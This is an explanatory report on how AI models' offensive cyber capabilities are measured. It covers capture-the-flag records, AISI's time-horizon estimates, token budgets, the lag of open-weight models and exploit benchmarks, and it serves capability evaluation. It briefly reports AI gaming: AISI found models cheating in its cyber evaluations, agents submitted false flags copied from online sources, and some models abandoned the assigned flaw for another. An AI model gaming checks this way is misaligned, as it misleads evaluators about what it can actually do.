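The useless AI appears to more than double the solve rate and to help weaker teams most, even though it has no effect. The ratio falls towards the top because both groups have enough strong teams to fill the highest places. In the real competition, AI probably did help, since even the top teams in the two groups differed in solve rate, and differed greatly in speed. But the data can't show how much of the 3.2 ratio came from AI and how much came from the kind of teams that chose to use it.

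*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 teams that all used AI on 16 challenges in a smaller student competition. On average, the 17 teams that directed a model step by step solved 2.7 challenges, the two that left the work to an agent solved 5.5, and the three that combined the approaches solved 7.7. This comparison has the same problem, because teams able to build and steer an agent may well have been the strongest to begin with. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that experience and engineering effort may have differed.

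### Six years of student competition records

CyLab, the security institute at Carnegie Mellon University, runs picoCTF, an annual online competition that drew 14,286 participants in 2026. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared the competition's records from 2021 to 2026. The table shows how many hard challenges the teams ranked 6th to 50th solved, how many points separated 1st and 50th place, and how many teams finished within a day.

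| Year | Hard challenges solved | Gap between 1st and 50th | Finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 points | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 points | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 points | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 points | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 points | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 points | 18% |

Among all participants, the solve rate for hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to over 18% in 2026. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years.

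Kearns and colleagues date the start of the change to 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. There were some early signs, such as more solves in the first 24 hours, but the largest change came in 2026. Agents explain this timing better than chatbots do. The timing also matches player reports in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026), where many players noticed a jump in performance around January and February 2026.

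The logs aren't enough to prove that AI caused the change, because they record what players submitted and when, but not what software they used. Kearns and colleagues consider three other explanations. They argue that the challenges were no easier than before, that leaked answers would have caused later bursts of solving among weaker teams, and that a more talented group of players would have raised everyone's performance. The argument about leaks is the most convincing, since solving sped up as soon as the competition opened. Difficulty is harder to compare between years when the challenges change. Some participants reported that their agents had submitted false flags found online. This confirms that people used agents, but doesn't show how much of the change the agents caused.

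The evidence that AI made players learn less is weaker. Among returning players, 84% improved their percentile rank before AI tools were widely available, and only 41% did after 2023. But percentile rank depends on how other players perform, so a player can improve and still fall behind stronger newcomers. The 84% also comes only from people who played in both 2021 and 2022, and CyLab had expanded its beginner track by 2022. An influx of beginners could have raised the returning players' ranks.

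### GPT-5's result and what followed

In 2025, Palisade Research entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live competitions. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that, among teams that solved at least one challenge, the model came 25th of 368 at ASIS, one of the year's hardest events, and beat about 90% at the other two.

People pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and sometimes passed back an error message so the model could fix the problem. The result therefore reflects a model with a little human help. GPT-5 solved only 10 challenges across all three events, but that was enough to beat nine in ten teams because most teams in open competitions solve very few.

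Fast agents look better early in a contest, before slower human teams catch up. GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS event before it dropped to 25th. In an April 2025 contest between AI and human teams, one agent was sixth overall after three hours, when its developers paused it, according to their paper *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). Kearns and colleagues report that the best AI team in that contest finished just outside the top 20.

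By 2026, AI was solving most of the challenges at some leading events. According to Macaulay and colleagues, models solved all but one of the challenges on exploiting compiled programs in the qualifiers for DiceCTF, a prominent international competition. At Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file so large that the organisers handed it out physically, a game on a physical console, and tricking the organisers in person.

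Results still varied between events. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reported that an "AI hacker" placed only 18th in the general division of the Codegate finals in Seoul in July. In August, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that top teams were using agents, so an AI that beats human teams is now often beating people who also use AI.

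A high rank may also partly reflect a team's budget. Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI during one event in October 2025.

### Does AI level skills?

The larger gain among novices in RAND's trial and the better results of picoCTF's first-time players suggest that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger people. Hack The Box also announced that AI "levels the playing field", but figures in the same announcement suggest that AI widened the gap in speed. Lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than their human-only counterparts, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, while the elite AI teams were about four times as fast.

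The William & Mary and IBM study also suggests that chat assistants are more useful to people who already know what to ask. An organiser told Macaulay and colleagues about an event for younger players where the model could explain ideas but not solve the challenges. Many teams tried to get it to solve them, failed and lost interest.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Experts who already solve nearly every task can gain little except speed, while novices can still solve many more. The result also depends on whether gains are measured as ratios or differences. If AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 30% and experts' from 60% to 85%, novices gain more by ratio (3 against 1.4), but experts gain more in percentage points (25 against 20). The gap between the two groups widens from 50 points to 55, so AI has not levelled skills in this example.

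The competition evidence suggests that AI probably helps many beginners solve challenges they could not have solved alone, but it doesn't show that AI closes the gap between beginners and experts. Agents may do more than chatbots to close that gap, because they need less direction. But the identical scores of picoCTF's top 50 teams in 2026 are poor evidence of this, since the competition had no harder challenges left to separate them.

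## Models working alone on bounded tasks

AISI has each new model work alone on a private set of tasks that stays largely the same. This avoids two problems with competitions: their records can't fully separate the AI's contribution from the players', and their challenges change every year. AISI also has a figure for how long each task would take a human expert, so it can convert the scores into a time horizon and compare models released years apart.

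### AISI's narrow tasks

AISI calls these tasks narrow because each one tests a specific skill in a self-contained setup. The skills include reverse engineering, cryptography, attacking web applications, and finding and exploiting software flaws. By July 2026 the suite had 96 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. These 70 are divided into four levels, based on the experience a person would typically need to complete them.

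| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical job, such as data analyst, but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which a program scores. A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI repeats each task, usually five or ten times, and averages the results. In its April 2026 tests, it allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones.

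A model's average success rate can understate what a patient attacker could achieve with it. If a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent. They often aren't, because a model that misreads a task once may well misread it again.

Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by the end of 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

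Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's next set of expert-level scores, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%, Mythos Preview at 68.6%, GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. The gap between the top two is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better. All four percentages would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each, in which case GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. Mythos Preview's score also differs by more than four points between the two publications. The top two models' lead of about 16 to 23 points over the other two is better evidence of a real difference, although it too is based on a small number of tasks.

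### From success rates to a time horizon

Levels of experience are a coarse scale, and nobody can say how much harder an expert task is than a practitioner one. Expert time gives a finer scale. AISI follows a method from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It works in four steps:

1. Give each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need.
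2. Run the model several times on each task and record how often it succeeds within the token cap.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. Find the task length at which the curve passes through the chosen success rate, such as 80%.

One way to write the curve uses odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure:

- Odds of success = (H ÷ t)^k

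Here t is the time an expert takes to do the task, H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly the model's reliability falls. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks like those in the suite that take experts 16 minutes. The table shows one possible curve through that point. It assumes that k is 1, an invented value that halves the odds of success whenever the task doubles in length.

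| Expert time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 8 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

On this curve the 50% horizon is 64 minutes, four times the 80% horizon of 16 minutes, so two reports could correctly give very different horizons for the same model. These times are how long an expert takes, and the model may be much faster or slower. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it fails on some tasks shorter than 16 minutes and solves some that take an expert hours. Individual tasks can also lie far from the curve, because how long a task takes an expert is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model.

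### How fast the horizon has grown

To estimate a trend, AISI takes the most capable models at each point in time, plots their horizons against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. The result is a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every d months, then:

- Growth over a year = 2^(12 ÷ d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower trend reaches 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two years. The faster trend reaches 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two.

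The estimated doubling time could have fallen from 8 months to 4.7 without progress speeding up that winter, because the two estimates cover different periods. The 2025 trends report describes task length growing from less than 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, at a 50% success rate, and calls 8 months an upper bound on the doubling time. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Leaving out the slower early years would by itself shorten the estimated doubling time.

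Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Even with the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours and up to about 12, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. In May 2026 AISI said it was unclear whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

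As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer headline estimate of the doubling time. Later evidence comes mainly from harder tests. For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected simulated network that GPT-6 Astra broke into on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. This suggests that the jump in spring 2026 wasn't a one-off, but a result on one network can't be converted into a doubling time.

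Other estimates support rapid growth. AISI calculates from METR's results that horizons on software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks, whose tasks take a human expert from half a second to 25 hours, and found that horizons doubled about every 5 months.

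That study found that the best models of its time, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, solved tasks that take people 6 minutes about half the time. AISI's mid-2025 figure for the same success rate was over an hour. The two estimates differ tenfold but show similar growth rates, which suggests that a horizon depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose, how they estimate human times and how they set up the agent. The growth rates are therefore more reliable than the horizons themselves.

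Earlier public suites are now mostly of historical interest. The best known is Cybench, which Stanford researchers published in 2024. It contains 40 challenges from past hacking competitions and measures their difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed, an approach that anticipated the later work on horizons. One advantage of a private suite like AISI's is that solutions to public challenges can end up in a model's training data.

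### Weak points in the estimates

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would still be right. Errors that grow with task length would make the doubling time wrong too. For example, if the times for short tasks were correct but those for long tasks were double the true ones, models that seemed to have gone from one-hour to eight-hour tasks (three doublings) would really have gone from one-hour to four-hour tasks (two doublings). A measured doubling time of 4.7 months should then be about 7 months.

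The data are also thinnest for the long tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Solving all six isn't conclusive, because a model that could solve only 61% of all possible tasks of that length would still solve six randomly chosen ones about one time in 20. Repeating the six tasks doesn't help much, because it measures how reliable the model is on those tasks, not how it would do on others.

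Because the trend is based on few models, AISI re-estimated it leaving out one model at a time. The estimated doubling time from before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means growth of between 5.3 and 7.6 times a year. So no single model produces the trend, although the check can't correct an error that affects all the models, such as wrong task times.

Saturation is a more basic problem, because a logistic curve can't show where a model's ability runs out unless the model fails some tasks. When a model solves nearly everything, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 200. AISI's fitting method penalises extreme curves, which keeps the estimate finite but means that the penalty partly determines it. The data support the conclusion that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are "well above the trend", but not an exact number of hours for either model.

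In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. An automatic check can confirm that a model submitted the right flag, but not that it solved the task as intended. Unless testers also read the records of what the model did, they may count some successes that reflect little hacking skill.

### What a larger token budget changes

AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it calculates horizons, partly because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate them, as it said in May 2026. The cap may make progress look slower than it is.

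Researchers can measure success rates at different token budgets in a single experiment by running every attempt with a large cap and recording how many tokens the model had used when it found the flag. Suppose that three of five attempts at a task find the flag, after 1 million, 4 million and 20 million tokens. The success rate is then 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million.

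McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, applied this approach to results from 71 of AISI's tasks, using ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each task with up to 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the cap, meaning that their success rates were rising by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. That threshold is low, so although the models had not reached a clear ceiling, the remaining gains may be small for some of them.

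AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one other recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is extrapolated, since it is longer than the longest task in the suite, so it is less certain than the general conclusion that the larger budget makes the horizon many times longer.

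For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Applying that increase to the 4.7-month estimate would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months, or growth of 17 times a year. This is only a rough conversion, because the 4.7 months came from a different set of models. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so a cap can hide progress even when it is the same for every model.

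Until late 2025, extra tokens mostly raised the cost of a test. Models lost track of what they had already tried, or failed to recover from a mistake, and then went round in circles. AISI and Irregular found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. McFadyen and colleagues separate three ways in which newer models improved:

- They solved tasks that older models couldn't solve, counting a task only if at least two attempts succeeded.
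- They succeeded more consistently on the tasks within their reach.
- They used fewer tokens per solution.

Newer models improved in all three ways on the cyber tasks, and the gains in reach and consistency were larger on harder tasks. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task increased about five to ten times for each tenfold increase in the time a person takes. The fit is loose, and a strong model can depart far from it. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens.

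Cyber tasks may be unusually well suited to large token budgets, because an agent can try something and see whether it worked. But feedback alone may not make extra tokens useful. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens gave almost no benefit on a set of medical questions answered without tools, even when the models saw a score after each answer. In the cyber tests, the software also reported whether the models had succeeded. A real attacker can often see this too, but each failed attempt might alert a defender, whereas the agents in these tests could fail any number of times.

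Each further gain in success rate also takes more tokens. In an illustrative example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, that is about 5.4 points per doubling, and reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult challenges first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is probably the most useful single figure for judging how cheap a model makes a task for an attacker.

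### Irregular's atomic challenges

Irregular's atomic challenges are another set of bounded tasks, in three categories: simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion, which means avoiding detection or getting past defences. Working with OpenAI, the company gave them to two of OpenAI's models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
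|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The first two categories are saturated, so they can show that a future model is at least as good as GPT-6 Astra on such tasks, but not that it is better. GPT-6 Astra's small gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in these categories are also poor evidence that the two models are close in ability. On Irregular's harder tests against real software and devices, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

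Evasion scores hardly changed, which a single average across all the challenges would have hidden. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so the two it never solved must both be evasion challenges. The small change in scores could reflect the mix of challenges in this small category rather than a lack of progress in avoiding detection. If the category consisted of two easy challenges and two that neither model could solve, both models would score 50%, even if one had become much better at challenges of intermediate difficulty.

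### How far behind open-weight models are

The most capable models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer, which can monitor them and cut off access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar scores and comparing their release dates.

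In AISI's July 2026 study, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on the 70 narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. This was true at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. After including results from simulated networks, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

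These comparisons used the 2.5-million-token cap, which could have favored the open-weight models if closed models make better use of extra tokens. AISI repeated the test with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before. AISI thinks the results slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

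Open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. An attacker who can wait a few months may care more about the lower price than the lag.

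The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best closed models have horizons 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight ones. If horizons double every 2.9 months, the same lag would mean horizons 2.6 to 5.2 times as long.

With its July estimate, AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. That month, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) jointly found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly behind the newest closed models. By December, the lag had broadly held, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October and available for download from November, did about as well as a closed model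 from June. That comparison used simulated networks rather than the narrow tasks, but it suggests that open-weight models did make the jump. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the closed models of late 2026 at some point in 2027, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

### Why a time horizon does not measure uplift

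In a time-horizon test the model works alone, so the result can be a poor guide to how much the model helps people. In the penetration-testing study by Yu and colleagues, the agent never got into the internal networks by itself, but most of the testers who worked with it did.

Expert time is also the wrong baseline for many potential attackers, because a model with a given time horizon can give novices much more uplift than experts. On a task that takes an expert 16 minutes, a model can save the expert at most 16 minutes. A novice might never finish the same task alone, so a model that solves it could raise their chance of success from zero to 80%.

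Even for experts, a time horizon alone isn't enough to calculate savings. METR (2026) points out that comparing what agents and humans spend on a task requires a common unit, such as dollars. For example, if an expert charges $150 an hour, a 16-minute task costs $40. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at $2 per attempt costs $2.50 per success, seemingly one-sixteenth of the expert's price. But if the expert spends 10 minutes setting up the agent and checking its work, that adds $25. The expert also has to do the task when the model fails, which adds $8 on average. Including the $2 attempt, the total is $35, only one-eighth less than the expert's $40.

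For an 8-hour task, the expert alone would cost $1,200. Using a model with an 8-hour horizon would bring the total to $285, less than a quarter as much, assuming $20 for the attempt, the same 10 minutes of supervision and the same failure rate. Longer horizons therefore make large savings possible, but the actual savings depend on how much supervision the agent needs on an 8-hour task, which testing the model alone can't measure.

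## Tests on known vulnerabilities

AISI's narrow tasks are puzzles built to have a solution. In other bounded tasks, the model has to attack an old version of real software, such as a web shop, a video player or a browser, from before its makers fixed a particular flaw.

Researchers test known vulnerabilities separately because public documentation confirms that each flaw is real, and they can check that an attack works on the old version but fails on the patched one. The results matter outside the laboratory because many systems stay unpatched long after a fix comes out. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's computers, and a Verizon finding that in 2025 organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

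News that a model can "hack" a program may refer to any of four tasks:

- **Reproducing a flaw:** the model gets a description and has to show that the flaw exists, usually by making the program crash.
- **Exploiting a described flaw:** the model has to use the flaw to gain access or control.
- **Exploiting a flaw without the description:** the model knows which program to attack, but has to work out what is wrong with it.
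- **Finding a new flaw:** the model has to discover a zero-day.

If a website's staff page opens without a password, reproducing the flaw is almost the same as exploiting it. But in a browser, exploiting a flaw is much harder than reproducing it, because a crash is useless to an attacker until they can use it to control what the program does next.

Four public benchmarks cover most of this topic. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can exploit web applications, with and without a description of the vulnerability. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) test whether they can produce complete exploits against harder targets.

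| Benchmark | Cases | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects | Source code and a short description | An input that crashes the old version but not the patched one |
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical flaws in web applications | The application's address and, in one setting, the public description | Any of eight kinds of harm, such as reading a secret file |
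| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code | Source code, a description and the patch | Up to 16 steps, the last of which is running the attacker's own code |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of Linux | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Capturing a secret flag by means of the intended flaw |

### Reproducing a flaw

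CyberGym takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. The model typically gets a 24-word description of the flaw and a program of almost 390,000 lines, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark runs this input on both the unpatched and patched versions of the program, because if the patched version crashes too, the model has probably hit some other flaw. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

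OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when given their descriptions and 3.5% without them. Adding the location of the crash, and then the patch, raised the success rate further.

GPT-5 had the best result in the original study, 22% on a sample of 300 cases. A year later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 74%. It called the benchmark essentially saturated because leading models could cause some crash in more than 95% of cases, though not always through the intended flaw. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so a perfect score would be suspicious.

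### Web applications, with and without a description

In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois tested AI agents on flaws in open-source software that had already been described. That test had only 15 flaws, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026). CVE-Bench, from the same university, has 40 flaws, all published within six weeks in 2024 and rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. For each one, the researchers took between 5 and 24 hours to set up the application and reproduce the flaw.

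The first agents did badly in both settings. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists their success rates over five attempts as 12.5% with the description and 10% without it, a difference of one flaw out of 40. With one attempt, the rates were 7% with the description and 8% without it. The description may have made little difference because the agents mostly couldn't exploit a flaw even when they knew what it was.

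By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs the harder form of the benchmark, in which the model gets neither the description of the vulnerability nor the source code, and reports the average success rate of single attempts. OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 applications. The score comes from the benchmark's first version, which had grading errors that later versions corrected, so the 90% may be too high. Those errors are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 8%, but the vulnerabilities had been public for almost two years by then, which may also have contributed.

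Exploiting a known flaw without being given its description is still easier than finding a zero-day, because the model is told that the application contains a critical flaw and what kinds of harm would count as success. Someone searching for zero-days may spend weeks on a program that has none.

### From a crash to control

ExploitBench records how far a model gets with each flaw, using 16 steps grouped into five stages. A program checks each step by giving the model's attack a new challenge that it can't pass just by printing the expected text. The model has to pass three rounds, each with the computer's memory arranged differently. V8's normal defences stay on. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each of four models reached each stage, counting the best of three attempts.

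| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Got beyond V8's protective barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 37 flaws and GPT-5.5 with 27, so a test that counted only crashes would have shown a modest lead for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview completed 18 exploits and GPT-5.5 completed none, though GPT-5.5 completed one when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. Models had 300 turns per attempt, each consisting of some reasoning and one command. Lee and Brumley found that most failed attempts ended for reasons other than running out of turns. They take this as a sign that the weaker models lacked the reasoning the task needs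 and that more turns would not have helped.

Automated reminders to submit partial results or keep going had mixed effects. With them, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside V8 on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because many of its runs ended early with technical errors. Differences this large between set-ups are a reason to give little weight to small gaps between models.

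Based on published costs, each successful exploit by Mythos Preview cost an estimated $700. Its attempts cost $204 each on average, so three attempts at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000. On the flaws it could exploit at all, it typically succeeded in two attempts out of three, which gives about 36 successes. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. This suggests that the model is cheap compared with a skilled person, although a bounty doesn't measure what the work costs that person.

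ExploitGym covers more kinds of software and scores attempts more strictly. A model succeeds only if it captures the flag and a second AI model, after reading the record of the attempt, judges that the first model used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the other on 56.

In spring 2026, with two hours per case, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in total and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but the judges ruled that the additional flags came through other flaws. Some models gave up on the assigned flaw and looked for another. The official score therefore understates how often the models could break in, since a different flaw would be just as useful to an attacker.

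These results come from programs with their standard defences switched off. When the researchers switched the defences on and repeated the cases each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The defences stopped most of the attacks, though a small part of the drop may have happened anyway, because models don't repeat every success even under unchanged conditions.

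More time also helped the stronger model. In a longer test that allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all its successes in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding more after two hours.

### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, based partly on ExploitBench, found the open-weight model well behind the newest closed ones. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, TechInformed reported. Neither model exploited any of the benchmark's 41 flaws to run its own code. The leading American models did so with 20 flaws on average, according to The Decoder.

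Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing a single exploit because the score is the average share of the 16 steps that a model reaches. The first two stages contain five steps, so a model that reached and triggered every flaw but got no further would score 5 ÷ 16, or 31%. Kimi K3's progress probably varied across flaws, but a score near 30% is weak evidence about whether a model can take control of anything.

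NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, describes the results as preliminary and based on a small set of tests. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results overstate the difference in what a member of the public could get from each model. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's standard filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first command in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. People who run Kimi K3 themselves face no such filters.

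Open-weight models soon scored above zero. In a comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3, released in August 2026, built complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues point out that this gap is too small to show which model is better. Even if every attempt were independent, the margin of error on the 2-point gap would be nearly 5 points. Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos Preview four months before GLM 5.3 was available to everyone.

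### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 100% and 39%

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and judged it the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability, at which a model (*Safety overview*, OpenAI, 2026) can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores for tests without the safeguards that protect the public version:

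| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | – | 70% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |

OpenAI built the second test because models might have learned about the older flaws in training. It contains 20 serious flaws in V8 from the previous three months. The drop from 100% to 39% is much too large to be due to chance in which flaws were chosen. If the 20 were a random sample of recent serious flaws, the model's success rate on all such flaws would probably be between 20% and 60%.

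One possible cause is contamination, meaning that the training data contained the answers or something close to them. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a benchmark from 2024. By 2026, most of the vulnerabilities in it have fixes and detailed public write-ups, so a new model scores higher partly because it has memorised those fixes and write-ups.

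ExploitBench offers some protection against the reuse of memorized exploits. The memory layout changes in every round, so copying exact addresses from a published exploit doesn't work. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with such fixed addresses, and none earned any credit. A model could still remember the general approach that worked for a particular flaw, and they don't claim to have ruled this out. But they saw Mythos Preview, an earlier model, carry out a plan that Lee had discussed privately with another researcher and dismissed as too complicated. No public account of the plan existed, so at least that success depended little on what the model remembered.

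The selection of cases may also explain the difference. Epoch AI notes that experts knew or strongly suspected that the original 41 flaws could let an attacker run their own code. The 20 recent flaws came without that assurance, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules.

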